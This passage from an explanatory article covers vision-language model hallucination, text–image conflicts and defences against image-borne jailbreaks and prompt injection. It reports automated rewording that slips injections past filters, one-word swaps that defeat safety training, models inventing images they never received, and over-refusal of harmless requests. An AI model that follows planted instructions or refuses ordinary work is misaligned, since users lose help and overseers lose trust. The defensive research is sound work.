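Hallucination is output that the input does not support. In a text-only model, it often means an invented fact. A vision-language model can also contradict the image. The most studied form of this error is object hallucination, in which the model mentions an object that is not in the image.

One major cause is what the model has learned to expect from text. Sentences about a desk with a monitor often go on to mention a keyboard, so a model that has just written "monitor" may add a keyboard that is not in the picture. Bayes' rule shows how such an expectation can outweigh weak visual evidence:

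$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{absent})}$$

Suppose nine in ten desks with a monitor also have a keyboard, so the prior odds of a keyboard are 9 to 1. If a blurred photograph is three times as likely when there is no keyboard, the odds are still 3 to 1 that there is one. Answering "yes" when asked whether there is a keyboard is then a sensible guess, although the user wanted to know what the picture shows. A sharp photograph of a desk without a keyboard should easily outweigh the expectation. However, a model doesn't explicitly calculate these odds, and it can give the expectation far more weight than this calculation justifies.

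The first widely used measure, CHAIR (2018), came from work on image captions. It is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image, so a caption that names five objects, one of them absent, scores 20 per cent. A model can improve its score by mentioning less, so AMBER, a later benchmark, also reports coverage, which is how much of the image's annotated content the response mentions (Lan, Walter et al., 2026, *Seeing without Looking*).

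POPE (2023) replaced captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bowl in the image?" *Nullu* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the model answers six questions about each of 500 images. Half the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last group directly tests whether the model answers from expectation rather than from the image.

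Suppose a model answers 100 such questions as follows.

| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 objects present | 48 | 2 |
| 50 objects absent | 20 | 30 |

Three common measures give quite different impressions of this model:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{48 + 30}{100} = 78\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{48}{50} = 96\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{48}{48 + 20} \approx 71\%$$

Recall is the share of present objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right. The model has a recall of 96 per cent, but it also answers "yes" for 40 per cent of the absent objects. High recall alone does not show that a model is accurate, because a model that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 100 per cent.

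Precision also depends on how many of the questions ask about objects that are in the image. If only one in ten objects were present, 1,000 questions would produce 96 correct "yes" answers and 360 false ones, and precision would fall to 21 per cent with no change in the model. When a clerk asks about something rare, such as a penalty clause, a "yes" is therefore less likely to be correct than the model's precision on a benchmark suggests.

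Some of the POPE benchmark's answers are wrong. POPE takes its labels from MSCOCO, a set of photographs labelled for 80 kinds of object. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) gives examples of errors, including a plate labelled as a bowl and a table that even people could not confidently call a dining table. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the images and found that the errors were unevenly spread across the benchmark's subsets and that the ranking of models changed notably under the new labels.

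HallusionBench (2023) used manually edited images and questions designed to bring out false expectations. GPT-4V scored 31.4 per cent on it, while *SABRE* (2026) reports 81.6 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models have probably improved a great deal, but the two scores may not be comparable, because the older score required correct answers to both questions in a pair and the newer one may count each answer separately.

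Models still make many errors on harder tests. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models with questions about several images at once, and they scored 36.1 per cent on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4 per cent and GPT-5 63.1 per cent, though newer models have replaced both.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

A model that correctly says a chicken has two legs may have counted the legs in the picture or relied on the fact that chickens have two. Researchers can tell the difference by editing the picture so that the usual answer is wrong. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares accuracy on original and edited images, and counts how many of the wrong answers would have been right for the usual version. It reports both results as percentages.

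| Model and question | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Usual answer given, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, is the object there? | 97.1 | 57.7 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5, how many? | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, is the object there? | 88.8 | 62.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, how many? | 84.1 | 19.5 | 73.7 |

When GPT-5 miscounted on the edited images, it nearly always gave the usual number. If the edits had only made the pictures harder to read, the wrong answers would have been more varied. However, on images from industry, GPT-5 did better on the edited versions (85.1 per cent) than on the originals (72.6 per cent).

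Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found that five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, often gave the answer that common knowledge suggests when a picture contradicted it. They added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their counting accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and 75.7 per cent of their answers matched common knowledge. For birds with a third leg, accuracy was 1.01 per cent.

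Vo and colleagues also found that masking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, so the surroundings were helping to trigger the usual answer. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the models used more reasoning tokens, then fell in the longest responses. The extra length may not have caused the fall, since models may write more about harder questions.

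An inability to count does not explain these results. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0 per cent on the altered animals but close to the maximum on a version of the animal counting test without the misleading expectation. Training them on synthetic drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs raised their scores on the altered animals to between 21.8 and 34.6 per cent. The training helped much less with other altered objects, so the models seem to have learned something about legs but little about checking the picture in general.

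Newer models do better on the original benchmark by Vo and colleagues. The best model of 2025 scored 20.25 per cent on it, and *SABRE* reports 60.3 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On *SABRE*'s own set of 600 automatically generated images, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 22.3 per cent. That set is meant to expose blind spots, so the score doesn't represent everyday use, but it suggests that progress on one set of altered pictures may not carry over to another.

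Invoices are familiar objects too, so by analogy the clerk's assistant is most likely to make a mistake when a regular supplier has changed a single figure, which is also when a mistake would cost the most.

### Answering with no picture at all

A simpler way to check whether a model uses an image is to remove the image. In 2024, Lin Chen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Pro answered 42.9 per cent of the questions in MMMU, a university-level benchmark, without seeing the pictures. Some questions could be answered from the text alone, and others had probably been in the training data. The group built MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen to require the image.

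Lan and colleagues removed the images more gradually. On POPE, deleting 75 per cent of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model by only about 3 per cent. The remaining tokens may still contain information about the missing areas, because the encoder mixes information across patches. But blacking out much of the original image also had a surprisingly small effect. With no image, all seven models fell to near chance, so they use the image but can pass the test with only coarse information from it.

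The researchers then hid only the object in question. With the original image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the object was there in 96 per cent of cases. This fell to 90 per cent with the object's own pixels blacked out, and to 74 per cent with a black box over the whole area. Some of these answers are reasonable, because a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove is still a good clue. In a better test, the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 per cent of cases.

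*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking about images that nobody had supplied. The test has 200 questions, such as what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models confidently described visual details over 60 per cent of the time. Adding instructions commonly used in benchmark tests raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

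Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it never received. They distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination because the model invents the whole image and not just a detail. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, it reported diseases more often than normal findings, and the most common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. In an office, if an upload failed, a model could write a convincing summary of an invoice it never received.

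### What blind answers do to benchmark scores

If a model can answer a question without the picture, a correct answer is not evidence that it can interpret the picture. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. Four leading models averaged 70 to 80 per cent across six benchmarks. The score also counts lucky guesses, so it can overstate how many answers came from clues in the text. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is 80 per cent accurate with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 62.5 per cent.

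A fairer ratio subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, $c$, from both figures:

$$\frac{a_{\text{no image}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

The table applies it to GPT-5.1, using counts from Asadi and colleagues and assuming that a random guess is right one time in four on MMMU-Pro and one time in five on the other two benchmarks. The last column gives accuracy after they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. All figures are percentages.

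| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing | Cleaned set, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 | 67.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 | 41.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 | 15.4 |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 keeps about half of its advantage over guessing when it is given no images. Scores on these benchmarks therefore measure a mixture of vision, knowledge and skill at multiple-choice tests, so a higher score may come from any of the three.

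The cleaned scores, in turn, exaggerate the problem. Removing every question that a model can answer without the image leaves those on which the text alone leads it to the wrong answer and those on which it guessed wrong. On MicroVQA, the result is a score below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned sets are suitable only for comparing the models used to clean them. Cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

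A small text-only model was trained on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Since the model cannot process images, its score shows how well the test can be answered from the text alone.

GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suspect that the model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it proceeds as if it had an image, but they did not examine its internal workings. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who screened questions by asking a model to guess have probably kept some that a model can answer without the image.

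Whether a model declines to answer when an image is missing depends on both the model and the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B received no pictures and declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 questions about counting. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B never declined.

### When the text and the image contradict each other

A modality conflict occurs when the text and image given to a model contradict each other. For example, a supplier might write in an email that the total is £1,250 but attach an invoice for £1,520. These conflicts can be accidental, since people mistype figures and attach old versions.

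Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested which source ten models followed. They took questions about pictures and had GPT-4o write a correct or a wrong description to go with each one. A sentence before the description warned that it might contain errors. They considered only cases in which a model gave one answer from the picture alone and another from the text alone, and calculated a text preference ratio:

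$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of cases in which the model, given both the text and the image, repeated the answer it had given from the text alone, and $p_{\text{image}}$ is the share in which it repeated the answer it had given from the image alone. The table shows results, in per cent, for general questions about photographs.

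| Model | Accuracy, picture alone | Accuracy, wrong text added | Text preference ratio, wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |

Deng and colleagues use "blind faith in text" to describe models' tendency to trust text over an image when the two conflict. The tendency was strong in most of the open models and in the cheaper commercial ones, but weak in Claude Sonnet. The ratio of answers that follow the text can understate the damage. Qwen2-VL-7B seldom repeated the text answer, yet wrong text lowered its accuracy by 35 points, probably because many of its replies matched neither the text nor the image.

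Larger models relied on the text somewhat less. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio with wrong text fell from 85.5 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 74.4 at 13 billion and 67.6 at 34 billion. Instructions made little difference. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8 to 14.2 per cent. Text relevant to the question had more influence than unrelated text.

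Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in training, since models see far more pure text than text with images. In their analysis, the bound on a model's expected error includes a term for the mismatch between the two kinds of data, $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$. With $N$ text examples and $M$ multimodal ones, that term is

$$\frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \ \text{ for text}, \qquad \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \ \text{ for multimodal data}$$

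If text makes up nine tenths of the examples, the term is nine times as large for multimodal data. The theorem makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it, because a looser upper limit on the error does not prove that the error is larger, and the theorem does not directly predict which source a model will follow when sources conflict.

### Why the preference for text can disappear

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, whose jailbreak results appear in the section on harmful requests, also tested factual conflicts and reached a different conclusion. The researchers found questions that a model consistently answered from memory. They gave it a passage that contradicted its answer, either as text or as a picture of the same text, and measured how often it followed the passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture about 2.5 times as often as the text on one dataset. GPT-5.4 also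 favoured the picture, by about 1.4 to 1, while the LLaVA models favoured text.

When the models received a text passage and an image of another passage that contradicted it, which one they followed often depended on the order of the two. The table shows a normalised gap on the same dataset. The gap is 100 if the model follows only the image, −100 if it follows only the text, and 0 if it follows both equally often.

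| Model | Image first, then text | Text first, then image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69.0 | 73.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.0 | 58.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −95.5 | −94.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B mostly followed whichever source came last. Eight of the 13 models switched preference when the order changed, and six did so on a second dataset. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite in Phi-3.5, which relied more on the text when the text came first. Since the models and materials differ, neither result supports a general rule about where to put the more trustworthy source.

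The two studies may disagree about text because their images differ. Deng and colleagues mostly used photographs, charts and diagrams from which a model has to infer the answer, whereas a text description states it outright. In the later study, both sources state the answer in words. Some of the apparent preference for text could therefore be a preference for whichever source gives the answer more explicitly. If so, a model may follow an email that states a total over a chart that implies a different one, but not necessarily over a clearly printed invoice.

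Research on uncertainty fits this explanation. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) measures how unsure a model is about each source alone, using the entropy of its answer:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) finds that a model tends to follow the source with the lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty, if the difference is large enough to overcome any built-in preference for text or images. A model that is 99 per cent sure of one of two answers has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that is split 60 to 40 has 0.97. As pictures were blurred to increase uncertainty, Qwen3's accuracy on the picture alone fell gradually, but when the text contradicted the picture, the model switched sharply to following the text. An assistant may therefore follow a mistaken email over a slightly blurred photograph that it could have read correctly without the email.

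Asking a model about only one source doesn't fully prevent errors when the image and text conflict. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), researchers told four 7-billion-parameter models to report what either the image or the caption showed. Accuracy fell in almost every case when the other source contradicted the one the model was asked about.

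Sound causes similar conflicts. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested a model on questions for which the sound gave the right answer and the image a wrong one. The model followed the sound in 42.8 per cent of cases and the image in 56.6 per cent. Further training raised the share that followed the sound to 61.3 per cent, but 8.2 per cent of the outputs were then unusable.

### The same question as text and as an image

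A model can also answer inconsistently when text and image have the same content. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of that text, and as a mixture of both. They measured how often a model gave the same answer in all three formats. To rule out reading errors, they asked each model to transcribe the picture and counted only the questions it transcribed perfectly.

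GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, giving the same answer in 90.7 per cent of cases, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 90.3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 54.3 per cent, and the weakest model scored 6.6 per cent. Weak models are inconsistent partly because they guess, and their guesses may differ each time. Another measure avoids most of this problem by counting only questions that a model answered correctly in at least one form. GPT-5-mini still failed 8.7 per cent of these in another form, and Phi-4 failed 82.3 per cent.

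Most models did better with text than with pictures, but not always. On newly written systems of equations, which no model could have seen in training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2 per cent as text and 75.2 per cent as pictures, while the small InternVL3-2B solved 14.0 per cent as text and 33.3 per cent as pictures. Even when a model had read every character correctly, colour and resolution affected its answers, but the font did not. Asking models to transcribe the picture before solving the problem helped some and harmed others.

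Models have even more trouble when pictures replace words in a question. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing one concept with a picture lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, and replacing more than one lowered it by about 20. Adding length alone changed accuracy by no more than one point, so longer inputs did not explain the loss.

For written text, at least, the gap varies, and training can reduce it. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested seven multimodal models on artificial pictures of text and real document pages, and found that the gap depended on the task and the data. Training a model to work from pictures, using its own reasoning on the text versions as examples, raised its accuracy on pictures to match or exceed its accuracy on text.

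### How a second source can correct the first

An extra input can also make a system more reliable. In tests by Deng and colleagues, adding a correct description raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5 to 92.3 per cent and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 85.5 to 92.8 per cent. In practice, nobody knows in advance which source is correct, but a mismatch between the two can still reveal an error.

Suppose the clerk asks whether an invoice is due this month. The assistant reads the answer from the email text correctly 95 per cent of the time and from the photograph 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. With only two possible answers, the readings disagree when exactly one is wrong:

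$$P(\text{disagree}) = 0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.14$$

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

The readings agree in the remaining 86 per cent of cases, and when they agree, the answer is right about 99.4 per cent of the time ($0.855 / 0.86$). The benefit depends entirely on what the system does with the 14 per cent of cases where they disagree.

| What the system does when the readings disagree | Wrong answers passed on (%) | Cases sent to a person (%) |
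|---|---|---|
| Follows the text | 5.0 | 0 |
| Picks one at random | 7.5 | 0 |
| Follows the image | 10.0 | 0 |
| Asks a person to check | 0.5 | 14 |

If the system always follows the text, adding the photograph leaves the error rate at 5 per cent. Choosing at random between the text and the photograph is worse than using the text alone. Only having a person check reduces the error rate, and this assumes that the person is always right.

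It also matters whether the errors in the two readings are independent. If the photograph reading is wrong in half of the cases where the text reading is wrong, both are wrong 2.5 per cent of the time, five times as often as before. This could easily happen if the email and the invoice came from the same faulty record. It would also happen if one model read both and the same expectation misled it each time. When errors are independent, two readings of an account number would rarely contain the same wrong digits, so comparing them would catch even more errors than it does for a yes-or-no question.

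### Whether models treat disagreement as a warning

Many models do not reliably point out contradictions between text and images. *CLASH* (2025) gives models a contradictory image and text and checks whether they notice without being asked. Most of the open models missed even simple mismatches. The leading closed models did much better, and targeted training substantially improved detection. In *CrossCheck-Bench*, Tian, Si and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and found that they recognised individual items well but did worse when they had to combine several clues to find a contradiction. For example, a model must combine clues to notice that an invoice's due date conflicts with its payment terms and issue date.

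*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) asked models about scientific figures and included premises that the figures contradicted. Among the stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted 91 per cent of these premises and GPT-5.2 resisted 81 per cent. GPT-5.2 ranked first for the quality of its descriptions but fourth for admitting that it could not see something. Several open models admitted this less than 8 per cent of the time. When models made up details they had no way of recovering, only 5 to 14 per cent of those details were right.

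A model could also signal a conflict by becoming less confident. This confidence is useful if calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. A system could then send low-confidence answers to a person. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores, which compare a model's repeated answers to the same question, rise when researchers damage the input. The scores rose above random variation in 112 of 168 settings with altered images and in about 61 of 120 with altered text, but in only 10 to 14 of 40 with conflicting text and images. A model that always follows the same source can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question may not reveal the conflict.

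Asking the model how sure it is has other weaknesses. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and found that confident errors came mainly from visual hallucination, in which the model misperceived something or invented it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written reasoning and measured how far its stated confidence changed. In 64 to 73 per cent of cases, its confidence in what it had seen hardly changed. After training meant to improve calibration, this share rose to between 70 and 79 per cent. The training may make stated confidence match the error rate better on average, but stated confidence is still a poor guide to whether the model saw a particular image correctly.

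Training a model to decline looks more promising. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training lowered the rate of unsupported answers about images from 65.4 to 7.3 per cent in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, while the model wrongly declined 1.7 per cent of questions about real images. For Aya-Vision-8B, the rate fell from 65.2 to 11.6 per cent, with 3.5 per cent wrongly declined. These results concern missing evidence, and a model trained to decline when an invoice is missing may not detect that an invoice contradicts an email.

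A separate program can also compare the sources, so that the system doesn't depend on the model to report a conflict. *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (2025) reports that confidence estimates improve when a model's answers are checked across modalities as well as against each other. The gain can be very small, however. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) scored how well each input supported Gemini's answers and tried to use the score to tell right answers from wrong ones. On its two sets of questions, right answers scored higher than wrong ones about 55 and 67 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Requiring support from both inputs improved this by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The paper notes that its benchmark doesn't isolate questions that need both inputs, so a joint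 check might help more on those. Directly comparing two separately extracted totals is also much simpler than scoring general support for an answer, and an ordinary program can do it exactly.

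## What defences achieve and what they cost

Comparing two totals catches one kind of error, but attackers can use many other methods, so developers usually combine several defences. They can check an image before the model receives it, train the model to resist attacks, check its reply, or restrict what the system can do with that reply. Researchers have studied attacks more than defences. Of the 88 works that Jain and colleagues analyse, 65 deal with attacks and weaknesses, and the other 23 inform their discussion of defences.

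### Checks before the model

Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the reduced image. This adds almost no computation, because the software has to make that image anyway. But the preview works only if someone notices the planted text, and Trail of Bits did not measure how often people do. A clerk might check the preview of one invoice but is unlikely to check a preview of every screenshot that a computer-use agent takes.

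A text-recognition program can instead extract the words from each image and pass them to a filter. According to *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), such filters, along with keyword scanners and programs that recognise suspicious layouts, neutralise image attacks with a fixed design. An attacker who can reword the text has a much better chance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four text filters against typed prompt injections. An automated search used each filter's verdict and confidence score to revise the injection, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three filters and 71 per cent against the fourth, PIGuard.

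Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate documents. A filter that checks text extracted from an image has the same weakness, and it has no text to check when the harmful content is in the scene the image depicts.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a month, ten of which contain an injection. If its filter catches 90 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean invoices, it would catch nine injections and flag about 100 clean invoices, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Staff who see mostly false alarms may stop checking them carefully.

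Image classifiers check for harmful content in the picture itself, so they can miss a danger that depends on the accompanying text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *VLSBench*, a benchmark of 2,241 image–text pairs in which the text is harmless by itself. They ran two widely used detectors on the images, and both flagged 0 per cent. Such detectors mainly check for sexual images, so they would not be expected to flag most of the benchmark, but they also missed the 343 pairs in its "erotic" category.

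Other checks look for signs of a computed perturbation. In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend "variant consistency" as one defence. The system makes several slightly altered copies of an input, for example by shifting the image, and compares the model's behaviour on each. A computed attack image often stops working when its pixels change, while an ordinary photograph still produces much the same answer. The check has to run the model several times for each request. It also does little against images that survive such changes, including images of readable instructions and the UltraBreak images that Cui and colleagues designed to withstand them.

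### Replacing the picture with a description

If a model refuses harmful text more reliably than harmful pictures, a developer can turn the picture into text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) introduced a method called ECSO, in which the model first answers normally, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If so, it describes the image and answers again using the description instead of the image. ECSO needs no extra training because it relies on the model's existing ability to recognise harmful replies and refuse harmful text.

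With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper reports a 71.3 per cent improvement in safety on VLSafe and 37.6 per cent on the version of MM-SafetyBench that combines a picture with written words. Scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, as expected if most harmless requests never trigger the second answer. The safety check still adds some computation to every request.

The result on VLSafe is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the harmful questions are typed in full and removing the image leaves a request that the language model can already refuse. On VLSBench, the text that replaces the image has to convey the danger. Hu and colleagues replaced the image with a caption in 200 cases. The share of safe replies rose from 16.0 to 22.5 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B but fell from 17.0 to 11.5 per cent for InternVL2.5-8B. They used captions for every request and did not run ECSO itself, but ECSO's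 second answer also relies on replacing the image with text.

Text descriptions also often fail to capture everything in an image, as Liu and colleagues point out. A description of an invoice, for example, might omit the account number. ECSO is poorly suited to prompt injection. A summary with one wrong digit does not look harmful, so it would not prompt the model to start again. Even if it did, a faithful description would include the planted instruction.

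### Encoders trained on altered images

The most direct defence against adversarial perturbations is to train the encoder on them. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann and colleagues took CLIP's original encoder, $g_0$, and trained a new version, $g$, to produce nearly the same vectors even for altered images:

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \lVert g(v+\delta) - g_0(v)\rVert^2\right]$$

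The inner maximisation searches for the change $\delta$ that moves the image's vector furthest from the original, and the outer minimisation adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement. The language model can stay unchanged because the new encoder's vectors for ordinary images remain close to the old ones.

Nasr and colleagues note that training against a fixed set of attacks has not produced lasting robustness, whereas searching for new perturbations at each training step has, but only against the kind of attack used in the search.

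An encoder trained this way performs somewhat worse on ordinary images. With a bound of 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 75 to 68 per cent on general questions about photographs and from about 37 to 28 per cent on questions about text in images. Under attack at the same bound, its accuracy was close to zero on both tests with the original encoder and about 31 and 11 per cent with the new one.

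If computed images are rare, the training would do the clerk more harm than good, because the assistant would misread more honest invoices every day and gain only partial protection. The loss is larger on written text, probably because small print depends on fine differences between pixels, which the training teaches the encoder to ignore. A company that uses a public encoder to screen uploads from strangers may still reasonably choose the training. It wouldn't protect either the clerk or the company against instructions in plain print, which the encoder is supposed to read.

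### Safety training with images

Developers can also teach a model to refuse by training it on examples that include images. The VLGuard dataset from Zong and colleagues contains a few thousand of these. Liu and colleagues compared VLGuard with their own training-free correction of the representation shift. Mixing VLGuard into LLaVA-1.5-7B's training data cut the model's unsafe replies on VLSafe from 61.53 to 2.03 per cent, slightly below the 3.15 per cent achieved with the correction. With a blank image, unsafe replies fell to zero. The model's score on a science test rose slightly, from 68.03 to 69.28.

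Hu and colleagues got much weaker results from this apparently easy solution when the danger was visible only in the image. They compared training on text alone with training on VLGuard's image–text pairs. The table gives the percentage of safe replies on the two safety benchmarks and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images.

| Model | Training | Safe on VLSafe | Safe on VLSBench | MM-Vet |
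|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 25.32 | 6.60 | 29.82 |
| | Text only | 99.64 | 13.99 | 30.64 |
| | Images and text | 95.95 | 21.26 | 25.77 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None added | 77.48 | 13.77 | 53.76 |
| | Text only | 99.91 | 67.42 | 46.51 |
| | Images and text | 99.19 | 78.39 | 30.27 |

LLaVA became almost perfectly safe on VLSafe but still gave unsafe replies to nearly four in five VLSBench requests. Qwen2-VL learned much more from the same data, perhaps because it was already better at interpreting images. But its MM-Vet score fell by over 40 per cent, while its score on the university-level benchmark MMMU fell only from 50.11 to 47.00. MM-Vet requires open-ended answers, so scores on it may fall more when a model learns to reply briefly or cautiously.

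VLSBench counts a reply as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning. After Qwen2-VL was trained with images, its refusals rose from 1.11 to 15.55 per cent and its warnings from 12.66 to 62.83 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from warnings, which are often more useful than refusals.

Neither set of experiments measured how often the trained models refused harmless requests. *Safety Mirage* (2025), which examined this kind of training, found that models learned to associate certain words in the question with refusal. They then refused harmless questions containing those words, and replacing a single word in a harmful question could get the model to answer it.

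It is hard to reduce needless refusals without weakening necessary ones. After a change in its instructions, Gemini 1.5 wrongly refused 10.4 per cent of borderline requests, down from 62.4 per cent, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8 to 53.9 per cent. Evaluations of safety-trained models need both refusal rates, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

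### Checks on the reply

A successful jailbreak of a vision-language model usually produces harmful text, whether the harmful request came through text, an image or both. A classifier on the output can therefore catch attacks without interpreting the image, and developers can reuse their existing text classifiers. The most convincing argument for checking outputs is that developers don't have to build a separate filter for every input type.

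In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters, on replies to harmful requests encoded as pictures. The guard can check a reply while the main model is still writing it, so a system can stop the reply partway through. It labelled most of the replies that complied as unsafe or "controversial", and rarely gave refusals either label.

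These results are encouraging for such a small model, but the false-alarm test was easy because it used refusals, which contain no dangerous instructions. How much the guard hinders users depends on how often it blocks helpful answers to legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and the experiment did not measure that. Some of the missed replies may also have been labelling errors, since language models judged which replies complied.

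The paper's lay summary says that a text classifier "catches the vast majority" of the attacks, but the researchers tested the classifier on only one of their four picture disguises and did not try to adapt the attacks to evade it. An attacker could, for instance, ask for a reply in a form that the classifier does not recognise.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives fuller figures for a similar approach, but for text. With classifiers on both the input and the output, the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 3,800 extra refusals a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent. These classifiers have been tested far more thoroughly than the small guard, but the results don't show how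 well they would handle pictures.

Output classifiers offer little protection against prompt injection, because a reply with a false account number looks harmless. A useful check would compare the number with the supplier's account on file, which requires a database lookup rather than another neural network.

### Limits on what the system can do

Most of the defences so far try to stop the model from being fooled. A company can also assume that some attacks will succeed, and try to limit the damage they do. In October 2025, Meta proposed a rule of thumb called the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of these three abilities: processing untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside world.

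An assistant that reads suppliers' invoices processes untrusted material. If it can also see the company's accounts, under Meta's rule it should not send payments or emails by itself. The restriction works the same way whether a planted instruction was typed, printed or computed, and it requires no estimate of how well the model resists such instructions. But it removes much of the benefit of an agent, because someone else has to make the payment.

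Asking the user to confirm consequential actions gives back some of that benefit. The confirmation screen should show the action the system is about to take, using details from the payment software, because an injection that controls the model can also control its summary.

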